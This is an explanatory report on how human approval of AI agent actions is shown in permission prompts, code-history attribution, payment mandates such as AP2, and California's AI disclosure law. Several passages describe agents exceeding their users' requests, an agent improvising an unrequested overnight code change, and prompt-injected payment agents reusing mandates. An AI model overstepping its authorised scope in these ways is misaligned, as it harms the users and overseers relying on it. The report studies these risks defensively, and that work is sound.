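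The signature proves that the refund was approved on the receptionist's phone. It doesn't prove that the receptionist read the card. Nor does it prove that the card was correct, because the phone signs a code and relies on the gateway to display what the code stands for. Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers and language models rather than people, so their results don't show how carefully people would read. In their experiments, the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. A small practice might therefore get most of the protection without the phone, but it would lose the signature.

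### Frequent prompts and broad permissions

Even a well-written permission request is useless if people stop reading it. Software developers have the most experience with these requests, because coding agents ask for permission to run commands and change files many times a day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

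People probably overstate in surveys how careful they are. In practice, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That number alone doesn't prove carelessness because, as Anthropic says, most of the commands are probably safe.

In a test by the company, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, according to the software website Hyrax. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that checks each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

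On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made this automated review the default for new sessions on several of its plans (Hightower, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in the change, since it says business customers who use automated review complete about 25 percent more code changes. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that the classifier would probably still have the better result in a less favourable test.

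Broad permissions can also cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a setting that approves everything without asking, often known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the user saw an uninformative prompt, such as one that showed a command but not which files it would change. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, we can't tell from them how often the setting causes trouble. But the two problems are connected in these reports, because people turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session.

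Letting users set their own rules in advance did badly in an experiment, although it looks like a good compromise. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

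One group of users reviewed every action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The first group blocked 60 percent of the excessive actions, the second 54 percent and the third only 40 percent.

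People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules were not too permissive. Most decisions came back to people as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133. Perhaps having set rules made people feel protected, but the experiment can't show that. No real money or messages were involved, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules, not at random.

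An action can go beyond the original request and still be approved, if the user sees it and agrees. The people who bought the lounge pass may have wanted it, but it is harder to believe that two-thirds of such approvals were deliberate changes of mind. With only 18 actions in about ten minutes, these people had much less reason to be tired of prompts than a developer at the end of the day. Limiting the number of prompts may therefore be necessary, but it doesn't guarantee careful approval.

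People should probably focus their attention on actions that reach other people or can't be undone, which are the ones the students wanted to be asked about. Developers seem to agree, since 77 percent of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Asking about whole plans may also help. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may just contain more to disagree with. Approving a plan covers a later step only if the plan specified that step in full.

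Users can check afterwards whatever their approval didn't cover. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A later review can catch a mistake, but it can't make the action approved, because the user had no chance to refuse it.

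The same applies to a command that a classifier lets through. By choosing the automated setting, a person permitted the command in advance if it falls within the task. Even if the classifier judged the command better than a tired developer would have, the record should name the classifier and the setting, and should not list the command as approved by the user.

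## What co-workers can see on code repositories and task boards

A colleague who comes across an agent's change in shared code can tell whether someone approved it only from the marks that the team's software attached, because they did not see any approval prompt. Most of these marks show who or what made the change, not who approved it.

### Badges on a task board

Linear makes a task board where software teams track "issues", such as bugs to fix. AI agents can have accounts there and use the same controls as people, for example to change an issue's status. Under Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)*, an agent should always disclose that it is an agent, and a small badge next to its name shows this. The activity feed lists what the agent did to each issue. Co-workers should also be able to see at a glance whether the agent is thinking, waiting for input, executing or finished, and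 to open its session for details.

The badge shows who acted but not on whose authority. An agent's comment carries the same badge whether a colleague dictated it or had told the agent not to comment at all, so the badge alone cannot show any of the five states. "Waiting for input" is more informative because it shows that the agent has stopped to ask. Once the agent continues, though, a co-worker has to read the session to learn the answer.

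Linear comes closer to showing whether an agent's work was authorized. When someone delegates an issue to an agent, the issue displays both the agent and a person who remains responsible, on the principle that "an agent cannot be held accountable". Co-workers know whom to ask and can infer that work within the issue was at least permitted in advance, but they must judge for themselves what falls within it. If the issue is to fix a login bug and the agent also deletes some old customer records, the same person's name appears beside both actions, even though the issue only covered the fix.

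### Attribution on GitHub

GitHub hosts repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. Each saved change is a commit, with an author and a short message. A developer opens a pull request to get commits into the main version of the code. Colleagues can review it, and someone with permission then merges it.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, works in the background on tasks that people give it. Copilot appears as the author of its commits and the person who gave it the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Each commit message also links to the logs, so a reviewer can look up why Copilot made a change. A co-author has normally written part of the code, but here may have only typed one sentence of instructions.

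The two names show that a person started the task, but not whether that person specified this particular change (directed) or only a general goal (permitted in advance). An unauthorised change would carry the same names. The logs may show which of the three applies.

Comments on a pull request can be better evidence that a person directed a change. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that Copilot acts on a comment only if someone with write access to the repository mentions it by name. If a colleague writes "@copilot rename this function", anyone can compare the request with the commit that follows.

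GitHub's search and its commit records use "author" differently. Since June 2026, a search for one person's pull requests has also returned those that Copilot opened on their behalf, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). This helps people track work they are responsible for, but the same person can now be the "author" of a pull request in the search results and only the "co-author" of the commits inside it.

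"Approved" has become ambiguous too. Many teams require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards this requirement. With the setting on, a pull request can meet the requirement without a person's approval, so co-workers need to check who approved it. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new commits, so it at least applies to only one version of the code.

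Another approval covers automated workflows, programs that test new code and may have access to passwords or other secrets. By default, they don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators can turn this requirement off. A run is approved if a person clicks the button, and permitted in advance if an administrator has turned the requirement off. Neither step means that anyone has approved the code itself.

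The author's name on a commit can also be false. For example, safnet (2025) made a commit that appeared to come from Copilot, and the only sign that it hadn't was the missing "Verified" badge.

### Sign-offs in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. A patch includes a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code.

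The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* (early November 2026 version) forbids AI agents to add a sign-off line because "only humans can legally certify" the statement it makes. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must not send anything itself. If everyone follows these rules, a person has either directed or approved each patch by the time a maintainer receives it, but the sign-off doesn't show which.

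A sign-off also doesn't prove what the person read. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, submitted ten patches to fix a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to reports quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Torvalds said that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation and the tests, and had reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers later found a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations run. They could tell from Torvalds's name who was responsible for the patches, but not which lines he had checked.

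For part of 2026, the kernel also required an "Assisted-by" line on patches written with AI. The rule came into force with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The debate behind it began in 2025, when developer Sasha Levin said in a talk that he had used a model to generate a patch. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that this surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

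The Linux kernel's instructions originally required the model's name and version. Some developers objected that this gave AI companies free advertising, and by September the instructions asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). One person on the kernel mailing list suggested that the longer version would let developers find the affected commits if a court ruling or security problem later concerned a particular model, but wasn't sure it would ever prove useful.

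On 8 October, maintainers meeting in Prague decided to drop the line. About 10 percent of the 18,533 commits counted for Linux 7.3 had it, although developers believed AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the line out on purpose. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted in July that at least one maintainer was deleting the line from patches before applying them.

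Co-workers could have learned little about authority even from an accurate line. David Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel developer, wrote to the mailing list that he needed the line to tell whether someone had used AI, but that it didn't show him how they had used it. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had his agent add the uses in brackets, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This list shows how AI was used, but it still concerns who wrote the patch and can't indicate any of the five states.

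The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to disclose their use of AI by explaining which tools they used and which parts of the patch those tools affected. Maintainers want this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A reviewer will therefore see the disclosure, but a colleague who reads the code's history later will have to find the email. LPAR, a critic of the change, warns that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect.

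### One user account for the person and the agent

PegasusAI Studio helps scientists run large computations on shared research computers. The facilities that own these computers need to know who is responsible for each job. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues built the system around this need (*Pegasus AI Studio*, 2026). Each scientist has a separate workspace, and every program in it, including any AI agent, runs under that scientist's account, so an agent can't use anything its user couldn't.

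The scheduler, which assigns jobs to computers, records an agent's job as the user's own. A co-worker can see from that record which person is accountable, but not whether the person or the agent submitted the job. This is the opposite of the weakness in Linear's badge.

Studio has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes for the user to make. At "approve", the default, the agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs confirmation to write files anywhere else or to submit a set of jobs. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The name "approve" is a little misleading, because the user approves only some actions at that level, and the others are permitted in advance.

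The default is stricter than it may sound. Users who turn off confirmation for routine commands still have to confirm every submission. The agent must also ask before it edits its own configuration, since it could otherwise loosen its own permissions.

Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot because "autonomy must follow evidence". Before they let an agent resubmit repaired jobs unattended, for example, they want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. Some cases have been encouraging. In one, an agent reconstructing images of a black hole had two runs fail because three of the four software packages it needed were missing. The agent rebuilt them with the user's approval, and the third run completed all 55 jobs. But the researchers chose the cases themselves, and most users so far have been Studio's developers and collaborators, so these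 successes don't show how often an unattended repair would go wrong.

To find out, Studio records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. The researchers had not yet collected any answers when they wrote the paper. The answers should show how often repairs work, but not how often a user would have refused one. Refusals would be just as relevant to autopilot, because a repair can work and still use computing time the scientist wanted for something else. The paper's list of the user-agent interactions that Studio records does not include answers to approval prompts.

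### An overnight commit

Suppose Priya works for the company that makes the dental practice's booking software. Under a rule she set, an agent updates outdated libraries (ready-made code) every night. At 2:40 a.m. the agent updates a calendar library. A test then fails, so the agent also changes how the software handles time zones and opens a pull request with both changes. Her colleague Daniel merges it at 9:05. At 11:00 another colleague, Mei, notices that patients are getting reminders an hour early.

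The library update was permitted in advance. The time-zone change was too if Priya's rule covered whatever an update needs to work, but it was unauthorised if the rule covered only library versions. Merging both changes into the main code was an approved action, because the agent proposed it and Daniel accepted. Daniel's approval doesn't cover the commit, which the agent had made six hours earlier. The distinction matters little for code that does nothing until someone merges it, but it would matter a great deal if the agent had changed the live appointment database overnight.

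Mei would see different things depending on which system the team used:

| System | What Mei would see | What she would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The agent's badge, the status "finished", and Priya as the person responsible | Whether anyone had read the change |
| GitHub | Copilot as author, a link to its logs, and Daniel's name on the merge | Whether Daniel had noticed the time-zone change |
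| Linux kernel rules | Sign-offs from Priya, who submitted the patch, and Daniel, who accepted it | Whether an agent had been involved |
| PegasusAI Studio | Priya's account on the job that ran the new code | Whether Priya or the agent had submitted the job |

GitHub would probably help Mei most, because she could follow the link and read what the agent did after the test failed. GitHub might also list Priya as co-author, but its announcement covers tasks that a person gives Copilot and doesn't specify whose name appears when a standing rule starts one. Mei would need the wording of Priya's rule as it stood at 2:40 to decide whether the time-zone change was authorised, and none of the four systems shows that wording next to the change.

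Under the kernel's rules, the patch would have waited until Priya had reviewed it and signed off. In Studio, the agent could have edited her project files at 2:40 that night, but the new code would not have run until she confirmed the job.

### Whether labels cause bias and shift blame

Labels may lead reviewers to treat agents' work unfairly, which would also give people a reason to leave the labels off. The kernel's guidelines allow maintainers to reject AI-generated work outright or give it lower priority for review than people's work. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) describes using such labels to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI.

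This shows that labels affect how some people treat the work, but not that the treatment is unfair. To measure bias, researchers would have to give reviewers the same patch with and without the label, and neither source reports such a test. The kernel's 10 percent figure may be low partly because people hide their use of AI to avoid such treatment, but some people may also not know the rule or may dislike advertising.

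Maintainers reasonably reply that they have little time and need to know which patches to review most closely. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, at first opposed removing the line. "All I want is the 'signal' that someone is using a LLM," he wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list, so that he could review the patch accordingly. By October he supported the removal. Extra scrutiny is fair if AI-generated patches need it, but when many people leave out the label, that scrutiny falls mainly on those who were honest.

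A label that showed a person's role might provoke less hostility. One developer, PeskyPotato, is generally comfortable with AI-assisted code if the history shows that a person is making the design decisions. This is only one view, but it suggests that some of the distrust is of unsupervised work rather than of AI itself.

The objection about blame applies to sign-offs. In the overnight example, Daniel's name is on the merge, so he may get the blame for a time-zone error that came from Priya's rule and the agent's improvisation. He may also have been unlikely to catch it, since people let most dangerous commands through in Anthropic's test of approval prompts.

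Supporters of sign-offs reply that someone has to answer for the code, and an agent can't. In *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit*, Cockayne (2026) credits AI in documents and specifications but not in commits, because the name on a commit shows who is accountable. Without such a name, co-workers may have nobody to ask, as happened in the dispute over an agent's contribution to matplotlib, a charting library. A person who knows they must answer for a change also has a reason to read it.

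That is a good reason to require a name, but not to record only one. Daniel should answer for merging the change, and Priya for the rule that let the agent make it. If the history contains only Daniel's sign-off, Priya may never learn that her rule needs fixing, and the agent could make the same kind of change the next night.

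## How payment protocols say whether the buyer approved a purchase

A shop that gets an order from an AI agent usually can't ask the buyer whether they approved it. If the buyer later denies the purchase, the shop may lose the goods and the money. Shops, banks and card networks don't routinely tell each other what a buyer has authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

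Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to show whether the buyer approved an agent's purchase. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The first version focused on purchases that the buyer approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that the agent makes while the buyer is away. It also replaced the first version's "intent" and "cart" mandates, although some guides for merchants still use those names.

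### Mandates and signatures

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates, or signed records of what the buyer allows, for every purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers a specific cart at a fixed price. An open mandate sets limits, and the agent can later create a closed mandate within them.

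As with the dental practice's refund, the owner of a private key signs the mandate, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone used the private key to sign exactly this content, but not that the key's owner read or understood it.

AP2 has two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the buyer sees the final cart and signs the closed mandates with their key, so the purchase is an approved action. In "Human Not Present" mode, the buyer signs open mandates beforehand and the agent signs the closed ones with its own key, so the purchase is permitted in advance. A shop that uses AP2 can work out the mode from the key used to sign the closed mandate, whereas traders on some exchanges type in whether an order is manual.

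The agent drafts the mandates, and the buyer signs them on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. The specification requires ordinary code, not a language model, to display the mandates and obtain the buyer's consent.

### Rosa approves a cart at $120

Suppose Rosa asks her agent for running shoes and stays to approve the purchase. It would go roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

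1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of it: one pair of shoes, $120 including delivery.
2. The agent chooses a card from Rosa's credential provider, which here is her digital wallet, and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows Rosa the cart and the payment. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both closed mandates with her key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks it and returns a token, a stand-in for the card number that is valid for this purchase.
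5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

The Payment Mandate names the shop and the card. It gives the amount as 12000, because AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies amounts in cents. It also contains a `transaction_id`, which must equal the `checkout_hash` in the Checkout Mandate:

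`transaction_id` = `checkout_hash` = H(`checkout_jwt`)

Here `checkout_jwt` is the cart record that the shop signed, and H computes its digest. Both mandates contain the digest of the $120 cart, so the agent can't get Rosa's approval for one cart and pay for another.

The specification acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job when the buyer is present. The protocol is more useful when nobody is there to click "buy".

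### Tom's agent buys while he is away

On Monday 7 December 2026, Tom, who lives in New York, tells his agent to buy "these shoes, under 130 dollars, before Friday". The agent has to turn that sentence into limits that a program can check. Some are in the Payment Mandate, and others are among the fields defined in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*:

| What Tom wants | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "these shoes" | `checkout.line_items` | The product's identifier at each of two shops, quantity 1 |
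| A shop he trusts | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | The same two shops |
| "under 130 dollars" | `payment.amount_range` | Maximum 12999, in US dollars |
| "before Friday" | `payment.execution_date` | Not after 04:59:59 UTC on 11 December, the last second of Thursday in New York |

Tom sees these limits on the trusted surface and confirms them with his fingerprint. The surface then signs both open mandates with his key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

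At 3 a.m. on Wednesday, one of the shops cuts its price to $124, including delivery. The agent fills a cart, signs closed mandates for that amount with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the item and its own name against Tom's limits, while the wallet checks the amount, the payee and the date. A shop that can't verify one of the limits can return an error and ask for Tom to come back and approve the cart. If he does, the purchase becomes human-approved.

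Tom's signed limits may still differ from what he meant. The maximum applies to the whole payment, so shoes at $125 with $8 delivery would fail, even if Tom meant to limit only the price of the shoes. Programs could also misread the units, because the protocol's definition of the amount range requires a whole number of cents, but a short example below it gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that read Tom's 12999 as dollars would let the agent spend up to a hundred times his limit.

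Vague wishes are harder to turn into limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. Version 0.2 has no standard field for "close to the main stage". The agent could list acceptable seats, or developers could define a new kind of limit, but a shop whose software didn't recognise the new limit would have to refuse the purchase. If the agent left the phrase out and the buyer didn't notice, seats at the back would pass every check.

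### What each company receives

| Recipient | Rosa's purchase | Tom's purchase | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | A Checkout Mandate signed with Rosa's key, and a token | A Checkout Mandate signed with Tom's key, another signed with the agent's key, and a token | That the buyer approved this cart, or that it is within the buyer's limits |
| Wallet | A Payment Mandate signed with Rosa's key | A Payment Mandate signed with Tom's key and another signed with the agent's key | The signatures, the payee and the amount, and Tom's limits on the payment |
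| Card network | The wallet may forward the mandate | The wallet may forward both mandates | The same as the wallet, if it receives them |
| Payment processor | The token, usually with the Payment Mandate inside | The token, usually with both Payment Mandates inside | That the payment belongs to this cart |
| Buyer's bank | A payment request, perhaps with a mark that an agent took part | The same | Who approved the purchase, but only if it also receives the mandates |

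The shop isn't involved in the approval, but it gets evidence that it can check for itself. The buyer's bank may get less evidence, even though it has to decide whether to accept the payment. AP2's documentation allows companies to send the bank the Payment Mandate and a mark showing that an AI was involved, but doesn't require either. With the mark alone, the bank couldn't tell whether the buyer had approved the purchase, because the mark would be the same for Rosa, who approved her cart, and Tom, who was asleep.

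The shop's evidence also depends on who holds the signing key. In one arrangement, an issuer independent of the agent, such as the buyer's bank, gives the buyer a credential to sign with. In another, called "Trusted Agent Provider", the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key after its trusted surface obtains the buyer's consent.

This second arrangement is simpler because the buyer needs no credential, but the shop must trust that the agent's supplier asked the buyer for approval. AP2 requires the supplier to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. If the supplier did not, the agent could approve its own carts, and they would look to the shop like carts a person had approved.

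### Visa's and Mastercard's signals

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, and each gives a shop different evidence of the buyer's approval. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The agent signs its request to the shop, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* describes two tags an agent can put on a request. One means the agent is only browsing, and the other means the user has authorised it to pay that shop a particular amount.

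The agent applies the tag itself, so the shop learns only that an approved agent claims to have permission. Rosa's and Tom's agents would both use the payment tag, because it does not show whether the buyer saw the cart. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* also describes signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment, which may give the shop further evidence.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and introduced in March 2026, is much closer to AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the buyer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one signed record, and the buyer must first confirm with a biometric check. A copy of the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent* lists two modes, "immediate" with two signed layers and "autonomous" with three. When the buyer is present, the record confirms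 that they approved the cart itself, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

Mastercard's scheme therefore gives better evidence of approval, but Visa's registry helps a shop decide whether to deal with a particular agent at all, which AP2 leaves to other systems. A shop could reasonably want both, because a reputable agent can still exceed its instructions and a valid mandate doesn't show that the agent chose well.

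### Disputes and liability

AP2 provides evidence for disputes but no rules on who bears the loss, which card networks, banks and the law still decide. Verifiable Intent also leaves dispute resolution out of scope. AP2's documentation suggests that a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the buyer's complaint. Before relying on the mandates, an investigator must recompute the digest of the cart and check that each receipt matches its mandate.

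How much the mandates help depends on the complaint:

- **Rosa says she never bought any shoes.** The closed mandates show that her key approved this cart. She would have to show that someone else used her phone, for instance, or that the screen displayed something different.
- **Tom says $124 was too much.** His open mandate permits anything up to $129.99. If the agent had paid $140, the same record would show that the wallet had failed to enforce the limit.
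- **Tom says he asked for black shoes and got blue ones.** If the open mandate contains the identifier of the blue pair, the shop can show that it sent what the mandate allowed. The agent may still have misunderstood Tom before he signed.

The standard fields have no place for Tom's original words, so anyone investigating the third complaint would need his conversation with the agent. Tom signed the identifier of the blue pair, but an identifier doesn't clearly show a shoe's colour, so the trusted surface should show the product's name and preferably a picture.

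Investigators must also be able to obtain the mandates. The shop or the agent may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate, but the specification sets no retention period and defines no automatic retrieval method. Its designers say such a method would be very useful and suggest requesting the matching record with the `transaction_id` from the Payment Mandate.

Repeat purchases will probably cause harder disputes. An open Payment Mandate can allow, say, one payment a month for a year within a total budget. By the eighth month, the buyer may have forgotten it or told the agent to stop. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* asks what will count as proof that a customer authorised such a payment. A signature from the first month proves only that the buyer agreed then, so the authority record also needs to include any later changes or cancellation.

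### Security and privacy

Security researchers worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a webpage or other text it reads. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that preventing this is currently infeasible. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the mandates to limit the damage. A manipulated agent could make Tom buy from the more expensive of his two shops, but the checks should stop it from buying a television or spending $500.

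This is a good defence when the limits are narrow. An open mandate for any of several hundred laptops under $2,000 would give an attacker far more purchases to choose from, and even the worst of them would have a valid signature.

A manipulated agent might also use one open mandate twice. Tom wanted one pair of shoes, but the agent could send his mandate to both shops at once, and neither shop would see the other's order. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it receives a signed rejection. That rule would be weak if the language model had to enforce it, so the designers want ordinary code to control the agent's key. Wallets, networks and processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

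*Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) criticised A2A, the messaging system that AP2 extends, for overly broad or long-lasting access permissions, weak customer authentication and missing consent steps. AP2, which came later, addresses much of this for payments through signed limits, confirmation on the trusted surface and expiry times. It recommends the shortest practical expiry time but sets no maximum.

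Mandates can also reveal more about a buyer than a normal order. AP2 therefore requires agents to hide details that a recipient doesn't need. The shop that sells Tom his shoes sees its own name on his list but not its competitor's, and the price limit is in the Payment Mandate rather than the Checkout Mandate. But one company may play several roles under the protocol, so a shop that processes its own payments could see that Tom was willing to pay $129.99 and might use that when it prices his next order.

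### Adoption and changes in 2026

Agents already make real purchases. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. It also cites Meta's statements that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent, that the average purchase is more than $200, and that 10 million Americans downloaded the app in 40 days. These figures show demand for agents that shop, but they don't show how many of the purchases had a signed mandate.

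There is more evidence that companies are preparing for AP2 than that they are using it. The payment processor Worldline explains the protocol to its merchants in *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. AP2 is also an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for shopping through AI systems. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension takes effect only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment providers. Many buyers are also hesitant to let agents pay. In a PYMNTS survey, 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorise a payment.

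In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops secure sign-in standards, as it announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing specifications for agent payments. Another group, whose chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how to distinguish actions that users initiate from those that agents initiate.

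Shops will probably have to handle several standards for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for one to win. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are working to make their protocols compatible.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards behind chip cards, has proposed a shared layer for card payments. Its draft, published on 1 September (EMVCo, 2026), describes "Intent Services", through which companies could register what a buyer had authorised and look it up before, during and after a payment. If the companies kept this record up to date, it could show that Tom's agent had already used his mandate, or that a monthly budget had run out. It could also give the bank information that AP2 doesn't guarantee.

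The draft was open for comment until 30 September, and no company has to adopt it, as PYMNTS reports in *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. EMVCo may later add an "Agentic Transaction Indicator" to show that an agent acted for a consumer. As EMVCo describes it, this indicator would be the same for Rosa's purchase and Tom's, so a bank would still have to look up the authorisation to find out whether the buyer had approved the cart.

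## California and EU label laws that exempt human-reviewed messages

A shop can check a buyer's signature on a mandate, but a patient usually has no similar way to verify a message from a clinic. California and the European Union now require a notice on some AI-generated messages but exempt certain ones that a person has reviewed, so a missing notice can also suggest that a person reviewed the message.

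### California's notice to patients

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The think tank FPF expects the instructions to help patients avoid "doom loops", presumably automated replies that never lead to a person.

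In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or video, it must stay on display throughout. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and again at the end.

"Clinical information" means information about a patient's health. It excludes administrative matters like scheduling and billing, so an agent that emails Mr Okafor a new appointment time would not have to add a notice. The law may not cover his dental practice anyway, because the only offices it lists are physicians' offices.

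A message needs neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider, such as a doctor, has "read and reviewed" it. If a receptionist accepts an agent's draft about a blood test and sends it, the message is an approved action, but it still needs the disclaimer and contact instructions because a receptionist's review does not count.

California's medical boards handle violations of AB 3030 by doctors, while licensed clinics and health facilities face the enforcement measures that already apply to their licences. The law sets no fine of its own, and it doesn't define "reviewed" or require a practice to keep evidence of the review. If a patient complains that nobody read a message, the board may have only the doctor's word, unless the practice's software kept a log.

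### What a missing notice can mean

If a practice obeys the law and sends a message about a patient's health without a notice, either a person wrote the message or AI wrote it and a licensed provider reviewed it. The patient can't tell which, but can conclude that a person knew what the message said before it went out.

Many patients won't draw that conclusion, though. A missing notice is easy to overlook, like the pilots' lost glideslope signal, and few patients are likely to know about the notice requirement in the California Health and Safety Code.

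When a missing disclaimer signals human review, a software fault can also create a false claim of approval. If the fault drops the disclaimer from an unreviewed message, the patient sees exactly what they would see if a doctor had checked it. If the law instead required reviewed messages to say "Dr Lee has read this message", the same kind of fault would remove a claim of approval. A dishonest practice could still add that sentence to messages nobody had read, but it would then be making a false statement.

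The presence of a disclaimer can be ambiguous too, because AB 3030 doesn't prohibit a practice from putting one on every AI-drafted message, including those a doctor has reviewed. A cautious practice might do this to avoid having to prove each review.

### How well doctors review AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested doctors' reviews in a 2025 simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor went through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

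- a mistake in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

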